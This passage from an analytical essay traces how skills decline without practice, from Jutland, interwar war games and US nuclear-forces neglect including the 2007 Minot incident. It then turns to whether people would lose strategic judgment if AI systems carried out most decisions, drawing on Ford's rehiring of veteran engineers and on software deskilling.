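from them. Evan-Thomas's battleships opened fire that day at about 19,500 yards, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Description of the Battle of Jutland* (1919), so with a prompt turn they could probably have fought almost from the start. They actually opened fire at 4.08, some twenty minutes into the action. In the first phase Beatty's battlecruisers scored six hits and took at least 22, and one of them, the Indefatigable, blew up. A second, the Queen Mary, blew up later.

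Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, thinks that both ships would most probably have survived if all ten had fought together, and that the five German battlecruisers would no longer have been an effective force. He blames Beatty for the separation, because Beatty had a report of heavy enemy ships nearby and did nothing to gather his own.

The same thing happened within the hour. Beatty sighted the main German fleet and turned north while Evan-Thomas was still coming south. The Lion hoisted a signal telling him to turn, but by convention a flag order took effect only when the sender hauled it down. Gordon suspects that Beatty's flag lieutenant forgot to haul it down for a couple of minutes. Evan-Thomas waited, and his ships then had to turn one after another under concentrated German fire.

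### Ships that saw the enemy and told nobody

After dark the German fleet crossed behind the British one and escaped. Several British ships saw it and neither fired nor reported it. An officer in the battleship Marlborough saw a large ship and asked his captain for permission to engage. The captain assumed it was friendly, but it was a German battlecruiser. The British sent at least 42 wireless and 85 lamp signals during the night, so their equipment was working, but they used very few of these signals to tell Jellicoe where the enemy was. He later warned his officers, "Never imagine that your C-in-C sees what you see".

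Waiting for orders was common at Jutland but not universal, and officers who acted for themselves had mixed results. Commodore James Hawksley led some destroyers to attack the retreating Germans, and Jellicoe sharply recalled him. Hawksley then passed up two more chances, Brooks reports. Rear-Admiral Sir Robert Arbuthnot chased a damaged German cruiser into the space between the two fleets and died there with everyone aboard his flagship. The scouting cruisers, by contrast, had moved to support one another that afternoon without waiting for orders.

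### Other explanations for Jutland

Nelson's experience was of limited use by 1916. His ships fought under sail at close range, while Jellicoe's had steam turbines, steel armour and guns that could hit a target miles away, and had to avoid torpedoes. *Weight of Shell Must Tell* (MacKay, Price and Wood, 2016) criticises Gordon for not discussing fleet tactics, and argues that the new weapons made it "peculiarly inappropriate" to give subordinates wide freedom.

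They base this on a rule that the engineer F. W. Lanchester published in 1914:

fighting strength = e × N²,

where N is the number of weapons and e is how effective each one is. The square arises because numbers count twice. If two ships fight one, the single ship takes twice as much fire and also has to divide its own. Counting only modern battleships, and treating them as equal, the British advantage at Jutland was (28/16)², or about three to one. An admiral with that advantage should keep his fleet in one line, with every gun in use, and avoid a confused fight in which luck matters more.

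MacKay and colleagues calculate that splitting each fleet at random into two parts would typically shift the ratio of numbers by 16%, which they think could easily overturn an advantage. A shift of that size could overturn a narrow advantage, but the Germans at Jutland needed about 43% just to draw level. The greater danger was that a single British squadron would meet the whole German fleet, as the Germans hoped.

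The square law is a good defence of Jellicoe's single line. It is not a defence of Evan-Thomas's delay in turning, since an immediate turn would have kept Beatty's force together. It is also not a defence of the failure to report to Jellicoe at night, because an admiral who wants to control everything himself depends even more on reports.

Jellicoe was cautious at Jutland much as he had said he would be, not because his nerve failed. He is usually criticized for turning his battleships away from a torpedo attack and so losing contact with the Germans. But he had worried about torpedoes since the start of the war, and his battle orders put keeping the fleet together first. In July 1915 and again in April 1916, he had written that he would not be drawn into a battle near the German coast late in the day.

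The German fleet had never fought a major battle and had little experience of operating far from its own coast. Its commander, Reinhard Scheer, twice steamed into the path of Jellicoe's line. He escaped, helped by mist and smoke, because his ships had practised a manoeuvre in which the whole line reversed course almost simultaneously. A lack of battles therefore cannot by itself explain why the British did badly at particular things. The difference in what each navy had rehearsed explains it better. The Germans had prepared for night fighting because they expected to defend their own coast. The British had neglected it, partly because torpedo craft in their pre-war exercises rarely found anything in the dark.

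Material faults explain much of the difference in losses. In a reply to Rielage, Steven Wills, a former American naval officer, makes this case by pointing to British shells that failed to explode properly and unsafe handling of ammunition. Gun crews had stacked cordite, the explosive propellant, outside the magazines to fire faster, and three battlecruisers blew up. The crews were breaking safety regulations and their superiors had condoned it, so excessive respect for rules is an unlikely cause of these losses.

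Sumida (2003), in *A Matter of Timing*, offers another explanation. He argues that the Admiralty had secretly planned since 1912 to destroy the Germans in five minutes of shooting at medium range and then turn away, and that faith in this plan held back preparations for a longer battle at greater range. Other historians, including Brooks, dispute that this was ever the main British plan.

Gordon's treatment of Beatty is the weakest part of the book. He presents Beatty as a champion of initiative, partly because Beatty's orders were much less detailed than Jellicoe's. Naval Gazing calls this too kind, and Brooks's account of the battle supports that view. Beatty also failed by Gordon's own standard. Nelson could let his captains act on their own because they already understood him, whereas Beatty relied on Evan-Thomas to follow his movements without making sure Evan-Thomas had the standing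 orders that called for it.

The best-supported claim is that officers too often waited for orders. James Goldrick, an Australian rear admiral and historian, accepts it in an essay in Morgan-Owen's *Jutland, History, and the First World War* (2017). He traces the habit to a culture of obedience to the senior officer present, which became worse once radio made a distant admiral seem present. He also blames Jellicoe's orders, which were individually sensible but together discouraged initiative. For example, Jellicoe told destroyer captains who needed to change position to save fuel by slowing down and letting the fleet pass. This was good advice, but destroyers would need to manoeuvre fast in battle.

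Gordon's explanation, a century without battles, is harder to establish, because signalling technology, promotion and Jellicoe's two years in command could each have had the same effect. There is little reason to think that a commander like Nelson would have destroyed the German fleet. Brooks lists the missed chances at length, but thinks taking them would have evened the losses without much changing the strategic outcome.

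### Getting initiative back

According to Goldrick, the navy had regained much of this skill by 1939 without fighting another fleet battle. It founded a tactical school, practised fighting at night and, when choosing admirals, favoured officers who had shown initiative in war. Of the 15 men promoted to vice admiral between 1934 and 1936, nine held the Distinguished Service Order, six of them for commanding submarines or destroyers. Admiral Sir Dudley Pound made captains steer their ships towards each other at close quarters without time to work out a safe course, so they had to rely on judgment.

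In December 1939 three British cruisers fought the German warship Graf Spee off the River Plate in South America. Their commodore had thought through and gamed such a fight beforehand. He and the captain of the Exeter, which was operating separately, exchanged no signals from the time they sighted the enemy until the Exeter was disabled.

The historian John Kuehn, also replying to Rielage, thinks instead that the navy languished between the wars and that mavericks and allies made up for it in the Second World War. If Goldrick is nearer the truth, the recovery still owed a great deal to people who remembered Jutland. All but two of the men who headed the navy between 1916 and 1943 had been at the battle. A service that had never had such a shock might not have known what to practise.

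### War games at Newport

The United States Navy had not fought a fleet battle since 1898. Between the world wars, its officers practised at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, in war games simulating a war with Japan. Players had to assess a situation, choose a plan, carry it out against an opponent, and then hear their decisions criticised.

*Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) argues that these games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to turning a battleship navy into a carrier navy. Both sides in the games had plenty of aircraft, so officers who did not fly learned what aircraft could do. The Hoover Institution gives the example of Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded carriers. William Halsey arrived as a destroyer specialist and left wanting to train as an aviator.

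The games also changed plans. After a large game in 1933, the evaluator's comments led the head of the navy to revise its plan for a Pacific war, and the navy carried out the new plan successfully from 1943 to 1945. This is the best evidence that the games were useful, because it links a specific game to a specific decision. But it shows only that they improved planning, not that they made anyone better at commanding in battle.

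People usually support the larger claim with a remark by Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet and had studied at the college in Newport in 1922–23. Nimitz said, in a remark that Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History* (2019) takes from Friedman's book, that someone at the college had at some time experienced everything that happened in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because over two decades of games someone was bound to meet most situations once, along with many that never happened. The officer who met a problem in 1925 was also not necessarily the one who faced it in 1942. Nimitz may also have been biased, as a graduate looking back on a victory.

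Other navies' experience makes the effect of war games harder to judge. Japanese officers had used them since the nineteenth century and credited them with helping to beat Russia in 1905. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* argues that their later games became too deterministic and that officers treated the results as evidence. That difference may be important, but it is easier to see when we know who won. The carrier battles of 1942 were close, as StrategyPage's *Wargaming and the Pacific War* stresses, and by 1944 the Americans had far more ships and aircraft. The Americans had also held large exercises at sea between the wars, so the games alone do not explain their victory.

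The most plausible benefit is that officers who had played through the same campaign under the same teachers had what CIMSEC calls a "shared mental model" of it, so they could guess what a colleague intended without a signal. Beatty and Evan-Thomas lacked this. No one seems to have measured the benefit, for instance by comparing commanders who had attended the college with similar ones who had not.

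Officers could not learn from the games what the people running them did not know. In the night battles around Guadalcanal in 1942, American commanders repeatedly lost ships to Japanese torpedoes that ran much further than they thought possible. An umpire who also underestimated the torpedoes' range would have ruled those ships safe.

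## Nuclear strategy, a skill nobody has used in a nuclear war

The officers who played war games at Newport later fought the war they had rehearsed, so they could find out which of their ideas were wrong. People who plan for a war between nuclear powers, including those who do so to prevent one, have no such experience to learn from. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945 against a country that had none, and nuclear powers have never used them against each other.

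In the 1960s, Alain Enthoven, a young economist, ran an office that checked military proposals for Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. In a much-repeated story, he told an Air Force general during an argument about nuclear war plans that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. If that argument were sufficient, long service would give an officer no special authority on nuclear war, and anyone could learn the strategy by careful analysis.

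### What analysts knew and what officers knew

Analysts did find weak points in accepted strategy. Enthoven told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that American strategy in the 1950s rested on the beliefs that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons and the Soviet bloc was far ahead in conventional forces, especially on land. Some people doubted the Soviet lead in conventional forces because the Soviet side did not have enough extra people to explain such a vast army. Raising that doubt does not require combat experience, and whether it is correct affects how much a country has to rely on nuclear threats. But one of the doubters Enthoven named was a general, Maxwell Taylor, so the challenge did not come only from civilians.

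Enthoven's retort is also weaker than it seems, because the general had experience of bombers, crews and orders, even though he had none of nuclear war. A war plan is partly a forecast of what thousands of people will do when ordered. The Defense Science Board (2008), which advises the defence secretary, found in a study of deterrence skills that officers thought the procedures for commanding nuclear forces were too complex. Air Force and Navy personnel made significant numbers of errors with them in exercises. An analyst who assumed that crews would follow the procedures as written would have been wrong, and could not have learned this from the plan.

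The plan was secret, so many analysts could not read it, and it could differ from what they supposed. From the 1970s, official policy called for limited options, meaning small first strikes on military sites that would avoid cities and leave room to stop. In 1991 General George Lee Butler took over the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to the Mail & Guardian, he cut the number of nuclear targets by four-fifths and concluded that the strategists had been living in a world of illusion while the secret plan called for a huge overkill strike on Moscow.

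This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A plan can contain both small options and an enormous one, and some targets must have lost their importance when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Butler was also campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons by the time the newspaper described his views. Still, strategic competence includes judging whether the means can achieve the aim, and someone who reasons well about limited war without knowing what the forces would do lacks that part of the skill.

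### Six armed missiles

The Air Force took its bombers off daily nuclear alert in September 1991 and dissolved the Strategic Air Command the following June. It divided the command's forces among organizations with other priorities, and bomber crews spent most of their time on conventional war.

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with twelve cruise missiles under its wings. All twelve were supposed to be unarmed, but six carried nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan. Staff at Minot had decided to replace one set of six missiles with another, and updated the movement plan but not the documents that crews used day to day. The crews therefore collected the original set, which still had its warheads.

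Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. None did so properly. If each group independently caught nine errors in ten, all four would miss the same error only once in 10,000 times. But the checks were not independent, because each group apparently believed the missiles were unarmed, so checking seemed pointless. The tow crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

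Practice at Minot had drifted for years. Crews had once put placards and orange cones around unarmed missiles, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper, and the board could find no written rule describing the markings. Tow crews hitched up the trailer to save time while colleagues were still doing the first check, which should have taken about 45 minutes. Some crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the contents required them to look.

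An analyst reading the rules would have counted four safeguards where there were none, and a general could have used this as an answer to Enthoven. But the generals had not known about the shortcuts either. Nobody above the level of the wing, the unit that runs a base's bombers, had properly reviewed them, and one senior commander later said it was a shock to learn that people were not following technical orders. The crews had the practical knowledge, and both analysts and generals needed to ask them for it.

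### How the panels measured the decline

In 2008 the Air Force also discovered that it had sent Taiwan four sensitive missile components instead of helicopter batteries. That June the defence secretary, Robert Gates, appointed the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, defence secretary in the 1970s. Its first report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), described a dramatic decline in the Air Force's commitment to nuclear work. The Defense Science Board's two reports described much the same decline.

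| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear flights in bomber crews' training | 10 of 12 (1992) | none in the basic B-52 course (2007) | Schlesinger task force; Defense Science Board |
| Inspectors' average nuclear experience | 8.5 years (2003) | 4.9 years (2007) | Schlesinger task force |
| Most senior officer on the Air Force's headquarters staff with a daily focus on nuclear forces | major general (1990) | colonel (2007) | Defense Science Board |
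| Large exercise of the whole nuclear force | held in 1995 | none since (2008) | Schlesinger task force |

Between 2000 and 2007, bomber navigators with nuclear experience were also promoted less often than those without it, at rates 1 to 14 percent lower. Airmen improved their chances of promotion by volunteering for overseas deployments, which took them away from nuclear units. The board's deterrence study found that bomber units had not practised nuclear alert since September 1992. Exercises ended soon after crews had readied the aircraft, so nobody learned whether the units could stay ready for weeks.

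Most of these figures measure time, rank and attention, and skill may not have fallen in proportion. A colonel who works on nuclear forces every day may understand them better than a general with six other jobs. The country also needed fewer specialists because it was cutting its deployed strategic warheads from over 9,000 to at most 2,200. But the Air Force had retired only seven of its twenty types of nuclear system, and each remaining type still needed people who knew it.

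The inspection results are the most revealing figures because they were meant to measure performance directly. Air Force units passed only five of ten nuclear safety and security inspections in 2003. They passed all eighteen in the 2006 and 2007 financial years, yet the Minot flight took place a month before the end of the 2007 financial year. Schlesinger's task force thought something was clearly wrong with the inspections. Most units knew the date in advance, and even a "no-notice" inspection came with 72 hours' warning, whereas the Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour. The scores showed that units could prepare for an inspection, but not how they worked on an ordinary day.

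The panels were also not neutral. Many of their members had spent their careers on nuclear weapons, and people rarely conclude that their own field deserves less attention. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Posture at a Crossroad, Defense Science Board Says* criticized another of the board's nuclear panels for consisting entirely of people from the weapons laboratories, large defence contractors and conservative think tanks. This is a good reason to be careful with the panels' claims about how much deterrence the country needs, but a weaker reason to doubt their counts of flights and exercises. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the deterrence study had begun in late 2006, so it was not a reaction to Minot.

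### Lapses in strategic thought

Flying armed missiles by mistake is a failure of execution. Handling nuclear weapons and planning strategy are separate skills, and a country could be good at either one without the other. The Navy shows how the two can diverge. The Schlesinger task force's second report, *Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission* (2008), found that the Navy had kept up its commitment to nuclear work, with some "fraying around the edges". But all its nuclear weapons were by then in the missile submarine force, so the task force expected admirals from the rest of the Navy to know less about nuclear policy over time.

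There is less evidence about strategic thought than about handling, and more of it comes from interviews. The task force reported a "distressing degree of inattention" to deterrence among senior officers and civilians, many of whom had no experience or education in it. The Joint Staff, which supports the president's chief military adviser, had stopped analyzing nuclear offensive forces itself. The Defense Science Board found that core courses at the war colleges tended to treat nuclear strategy as a historical artifact or a minor part of a general theory of coercion. It warned that the country faced about $100 billion of decisions on nuclear forces "with an eroded capability to think about these issues".

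Senior leaders did not routinely take part in war games involving nuclear weapons. Military exercises seldom included an enemy's use of them, and in the few cases the board heard about, the controllers usually had to reset the exercise because the decision-makers did not know what to do. The board called these cases anecdotal and did not say how many there were. The cases are still better evidence than the course lists, because they describe people failing at the task itself.

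The board also cited American officials' misreading of Saddam Hussein in 1990 and 1991 as proof that the country needed to understand its adversaries better. The episode is a reasonable argument for studying foreign leaders but poor evidence of decline, because the Strategic Air Command still existed then and the long neglect had barely begun.

Britain may have had a similar lapse. Engelsberg Ideas' *Michael Quinlan and Europe's forgotten nuclear wisdom* suggests that few civil servants now recognise the name of Sir Michael Quinlan, the government's leading in-house thinker on nuclear strategy for most of the Cold War, though people can forget a name and keep the ideas. Quinlan's career also supports Enthoven, because he was a civil servant who became an authority on nuclear war without holding a military command.

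Neglect of handling and neglect of strategy can reinforce each other. An experienced B-52 commander told the panel investigating Minot, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." Crews who see no purpose in a procedure have less reason to resist a shortcut, and leaders who seldom think about deterrence are poorly prepared to explain that purpose. This probably contributed to the Minot error, though the investigators could not show that it was the cause.

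### What the Air Force repaired

Advisers had repeatedly warned the Pentagon. In 1995 an advisory committee wrote that the remaining pool of experienced bomber crews would not last unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it. In 1998 another panel asked defence leaders to reverse the falling value of nuclear experience, and ten years later the Defense Science Board marked that recommendation "not done".

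After Minot the Air Force moved much faster. By December 2008 it had acted on 30 of the 33 recommendations in Schlesinger's first report. It decided to create a Global Strike Command for its nuclear forces and a headquarters office only for nuclear matters. It tightened inspections and control of sensitive parts, and planned to have B-52 squadrons take turns focusing on nuclear work. These changes mostly concerned organization and handling. In its second report, the task force also recommended more teaching of deterrence and war games for senior leaders, which take longer to have an effect.

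The handling problems came back in another form. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests. That November Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced that two reviews of the nuclear forces had found shortages of staff and skill, a culture of micromanagement and too much inspection, and poor follow-up by senior leaders. The 2008 panels had asked for more frequent and rigorous inspections, so one of their remedies had apparently become a problem. The pressure to get perfect scores gave officers a reason to cheat, which made the scores an even worse measure of what they knew.

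Both reviews were mainly about the people who operate and maintain the weapons, so they don't establish whether strategic expertise recovered. A full recovery is harder because officers who started out during the years the panels criticised could by 2026 be generals. A major who was 35 in 2008, for example, was 53 in 2026. Better courses since then may have made up for this, but course lists show only that the military is teaching the subject again. It is much harder to show that its leaders' judgment has improved.

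### Why nobody would notice bad strategy

Deterrence is supposed to prevent an attack, but the absence of an attack doesn't show that deterrence worked, because the enemy may never have considered attacking. The Schlesinger task force wrote that deterrence is doing its job every day that nobody attacks the United States or its allies with nuclear weapons. By that standard, even a government with a terrible strategy is succeeding until a nuclear attack happens.

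A rough calculation shows how little a peaceful period can reveal. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a hostile government seriously considers a nuclear attack, and that a good strategy would stop 95% of such attacks but a poor one only 50%. The yearly chance of an attack is then

good strategy: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%

poor strategy: 0.02 × 0.50 = 1%.

The poor strategy is ten times as dangerous. Yet the chance of no attack in the 17 years from 1991 to 2008 is about 98% with the good strategy (0.999¹⁷) and 84% with the poor one (0.99¹⁷). Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 54% confident afterward that the strategy was good. After 80 years without an attack, the figure would be 67%, assuming the strategy had stayed the same.

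These numbers are invented, and more frequent crises would make peace better evidence. If an enemy seriously considered attacking about once in ten years instead of once in fifty, 17 peaceful years would raise the figure to 69%. But people would then have to agree on what counted as a crisis and why it ended peacefully, and they often don't. For example, the Schlesinger task force counts the 1991 Gulf War as a success for nuclear threats, because the American secretary of state warned Iraq of a "terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, and evidence after the war showed that Iraq had taken the threat seriously. The Defense Science Board uses the same war as an example of how the United States failed to understand Saddam Hussein, who apparently believed that it would not fight if it might suffer heavy casualties. Both may be right, since he could have feared one threat and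 dismissed the other. But then the same war is evidence of both good and bad judgment, and there are very few other wars to study.

Long periods without a crisis can contribute to a decline in strategic skill as well as hide it. Schlesinger's task force warned that uneventful years can wear down vigilance. Promotion boards may also reasonably prefer officers who can show results, and someone who has spent twenty years helping to prevent a war has none that a board can check. Designers who assess old warheads without nuclear tests can still run experiments that could prove part of a calculation wrong. A strategist's central claim is harder to test because it is about what a foreign leader would decide in a crisis that may never come.

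Some parts of strategic competence can still be tested in peacetime. Staff can compare the war plan with what the president believes it contains, and exercises can show whether leaders know their options and can choose between them in time. When leaders get lost during an exercise, controllers could record where and make them continue instead of starting over. The military could then track the number of failures from year to year. Exercises would not show whether the leaders' choices would deter a real enemy, because the people playing the enemy can only guess how it would respond.

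## Whether people would lose strategic skill if AI carried out their decisions

Analysts and generals who wanted to know how nuclear missiles were really checked at Minot could have asked the crews. If AI systems carried out most decisions, people who set goals might eventually have no experienced colleagues to ask. The argument that this would make them worse at setting goals runs as follows:

1. People choose aims well only if they know what is possible.
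2. They learn what is possible largely by carrying out decisions, or from others who do.
3. AI systems will take over most of that work.
4. The people who once did the work will retire, and their successors will never have done it.
5. The successors will therefore set worse goals, and may not notice.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments step by step as AI replaces their work. Their main concern is that companies and states would have less reason to serve people they no longer needed, which could happen even if people's judgment were as good as ever. Losing the skill to set goals is a separate problem, though it would presumably make the loss of influence harder to resist.

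### Learning what is possible

People can often tell that an aim is worthwhile without knowing how to reach it. A patient who wants to walk again does not need to understand surgery. But to choose between a risky operation that might let her walk and a safer one that would only ease her pain, she needs to know how likely each is to work. Most strategic choices are like hers, because money and time spent on one aim are not available for another. But the knowledge they require is not always tacit. EDF could have learned from its own records that 54 months was too short for Flamanville 3.

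The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives the strongest reasons for thinking that such knowledge comes from practice. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she considers people who supervise autonomous weapons or automated cyber defences and can veto the system's proposed actions. She argues that people are qualified to overrule a decision only if they have made many decisions of the same kind, learned from their mistakes, and been corrected by experts. If machines make all these decisions, nobody gets that practice. Supervising would not teach the skill either, because a supervisor might have a fraction of a second to act and dozens or hundreds of machines to watch. Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) similarly argues that soldiers acquire military virtues through practice on the job and would lose them over time as autonomous weapons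 took over their work.

Both write about moral skill, such as knowing when force is justified and how much to use. Much of the military writing on autonomous weapons has the same focus. *Conscientious Centaurs*, published by Marine Corps University, deals with moral injury, the lasting distress of people who have acted against their conscience. Choosing a realistic objective is a different skill for a commander, and vetoing one shot is a much smaller decision than choosing a campaign. Vallor's reasoning about practice applies to both skills, but it is based on theories of expertise, not measurements. She accepts that whether a given technology reduces skill is an empirical question.

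Unlike Vallor, Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. If the same is true of strategy, training individuals better would not be enough. For example, the manager of the W76 programme knew that the Fogbank plant was late, but had no authority over the people building it.

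A stronger objection to Vallor is that people have always learned much of strategy second-hand. Alain Enthoven and Michael Quinlan became authorities on nuclear war without commanding anything. Ministers set aims for hospitals and armies they have never worked in. Someone who has studied twenty wars may also judge the next war better than someone who fought in only one, because that one experience could be misleading.

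But second-hand knowledge has to start with somebody who did the work. When laboratories tried to learn about the TEA laser from an intermediary who had never built one, they failed. A minister can manage without having run a hospital because she can consult people who have. The argument therefore requires only that strategists be able to learn from somebody who has carried out decisions, which is much easier to accept than the claim that they must have done so themselves. A generation of strategists could learn second-hand without losing anything, as long as enough people still did some of the work and the strategists listened to them.

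### How much of the work AI already does

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in carrying out decisions, because a company that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind rivals that let AI systems decide. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop developing a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Human skill could therefore start to decline before AI can replace it.

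*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, AI might never take over all the work, but disinvestment could also become more harmful, since employers would need skills that nobody had learned.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, which supports Vallor's doubt that people can keep a skill by supervising.

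Claude also "led" 26% of Anthropic's work on developing its models in August, up from almost none in February, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, which presumably includes the 26%, Claude did at least large parts under close human direction. Anthropic estimated Claude's share from ratings by its own models. The company is also bound to use Claude more than most other companies do, so these figures are weak evidence of how far AI has taken over execution elsewhere.

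Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers many more people, drawing on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, which is nearly the same division of labour that the argument assumes. The more a person knew about the field, the more work Claude did per instruction, which suggests that expertise still helps people direct AI. But experts may bring different tasks, and most of them presumably gained their expertise before such agents existed. The study therefore can't show whether people who start out by delegating will become experts.

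AI systems are also getting better at choosing what to do next. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People usually learn to set large aims by first setting small ones. A young scientist chooses her next experiment years before she chooses a research programme. If AI systems made the small choices, she would lose practice at choosing as well as at executing. The argument may therefore be too optimistic in assuming that people would keep practising how to choose aims.

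### What AI had to do with Ford's rehiring

In June 2026 many news outlets reported, partly correctly, that Ford had rehired 350 experienced engineers because its AI had failed. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired them over three years and that some came from its suppliers. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) adds that the number includes promotions.

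AI did play a part. Charles Poon, who runs Ford's hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly expected a high-quality product from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements". Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* reports that many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve the tools. According to CBT News, the automated systems did especially badly when data was incomplete or thin.

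Ford most likely lost experienced people, for whatever reason, and then found that AI working from its written requirements could not replace them. Those requirements were explicit knowledge and evidently left out much of what the veterans knew. Stan notes that Poon was vague about why they had left, and the case does not show that AI drove them out or made anyone at Ford forget anything. Ford still uses AI with more than 1,000 cameras to check vehicles in 33 plants, and the veterans have been retraining its tools.

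Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality. The company credits both the veterans and AI, and nobody has separated their effects. Ford still expected to spend more than $1 billion on warranty and material costs for recalls in 2026.

The most relevant part of the story is the weekly design reviews, where the veterans look for likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They use their experience of carrying out plans to judge, on a small scale, whether the means can achieve the aim. Ford could hire them because they were still working or willing to return. If careers last forty years and starting dates are evenly spread, half of the people with hands-on experience will have retired twenty years after newcomers stop getting any. A company that waited that long would have fewer people to call, and they would be more out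 of practice.

### Whether software will go the way of Fogbank

*The West Forgot How to Make Things*, an essay published in April 2026 by a manager of engineering teams in Ukraine, predicts that software companies will repeat the history of the Stinger and Fogbank. In the author's account, an industry builds an ability over decades, finds a cheaper substitute, stops training people, and discovers its mistake in a crisis. The substitute in defence was the peace dividend, the money governments saved on weapons after the Cold War, and in software it is AI. The author adds that the "timelines are identical", a line quoted in Feedbagel's *How the West Lost Its Manufacturing and Software Engineering Capabilities*.

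The timelines can't be identical yet, because the United States went 18 years without ordering a Stinger, whereas AI systems have been writing most of the code at leading companies for a couple of years at most. The two military cases also fit the author's pattern less well than the essay suggests. Missing parts probably delayed the Stinger more than missing skill did, and nobody at the original Fogbank plant knew that the impurity was essential. A reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, made a similar objection, comparing Fogbank to a clean rewrite of a program that doesn't match the original because the original depended on a bug nobody had noticed.

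To show how rare good candidates are, the author reports that 2,253 people applied in a recent hiring round, 2,069 were disqualified and four were hired. Another reader replied that the share hired shows only how many jobs there were. The share disqualified, 92%, is slightly more informative, but it can't show that skill has declined without figures from earlier years.

The critics' best reply is that programmers have always worked on layers of abstraction, each hiding the details of the one below. Few programmers now write assembly language, which is close to the machine's instructions, and few engineers draw blueprints by hand. Better tools made these skills rare, and specialists kept as much of them as anyone needed. On this view, AI is one more layer, and there is little reason to regret losing the skill of typing code.

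This reply works for many individual skills, but an AI agent differs from the older layers. A compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, follows exact rules and very rarely makes a mistake, so most programmers can safely ignore how it works. Still, one of the essay's defenders pointed out that a programmer who ignores assembly language has no idea where to look when a strange compiler bug appears. An AI agent has to interpret requests that may be ambiguous, and it can misunderstand one while producing something that looks right. The critics will be right if AI becomes about as dependable as a compiler, which it may well do, but until then somebody has to be able to find its mistakes.

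An engineer at a large technology company describes the change firsthand in The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*. After more than a decade of programming, the engineer took a coding test and gave up almost at once. The engineer could still explain and even teach the solution, but could no longer write it. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that someone with both skills may lose the ability to execute first and keep the ability to plan for some time. It doesn't show how well someone who had never learned to execute would plan.

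The same engineer mentions a familiar type in the industry, the ambitious manager who doesn't understand the work and demands it by an impossible date. This fits the argument that people who have never done the work are bad at judging the means to an end. Still, the engineer expects AI to improve so fast that it won't matter if most people lose their coding skill, and expects the best engineers to keep understanding what lies underneath.

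### Practice without the real work

AI might also make people better strategists than they have ever been. A general may fight only one major war in a career, and a manager may build only one reactor. EDF's managers waited more than 18 years after their first estimate to see Flamanville 3 supply the grid. In a single year, an AI system could take a trainee through a hundred simulated reactor projects with late drawings, failed welds and suppliers who refuse to hire, and explain after each one where her plan went wrong. When decisions are rare and their results take years to appear, this training could easily teach more than a career of making them.

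Vallor doubted in 2013 that simulators could have the "situational richness and moral gravity" that produces real virtue. Simulations are likely to become much richer than those she knew, though it is harder to see how they could recreate the knowledge that real people will die. She also suggested that AI could show soldiers how well their habits and decisions matched military norms. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she treats such gains in skill as a real possibility, but thinks market and cultural forces are not encouraging them.

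A simulation can also teach mistakes. American war games could not prepare officers for the range of Japanese torpedoes if the umpires underestimated it too. An AI simulator used everywhere could teach the same error to a whole profession. Its makers can correct such errors by comparing its predictions with the results of real projects, which will continue even if AI carries them out. Practising with an AI simulator is therefore most promising in fields such as large construction projects, where there are enough real cases to correct the simulator but too few for any one person to learn from. It is least reliable for a war between nuclear powers, because there are no real cases.

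### Who would check the AI

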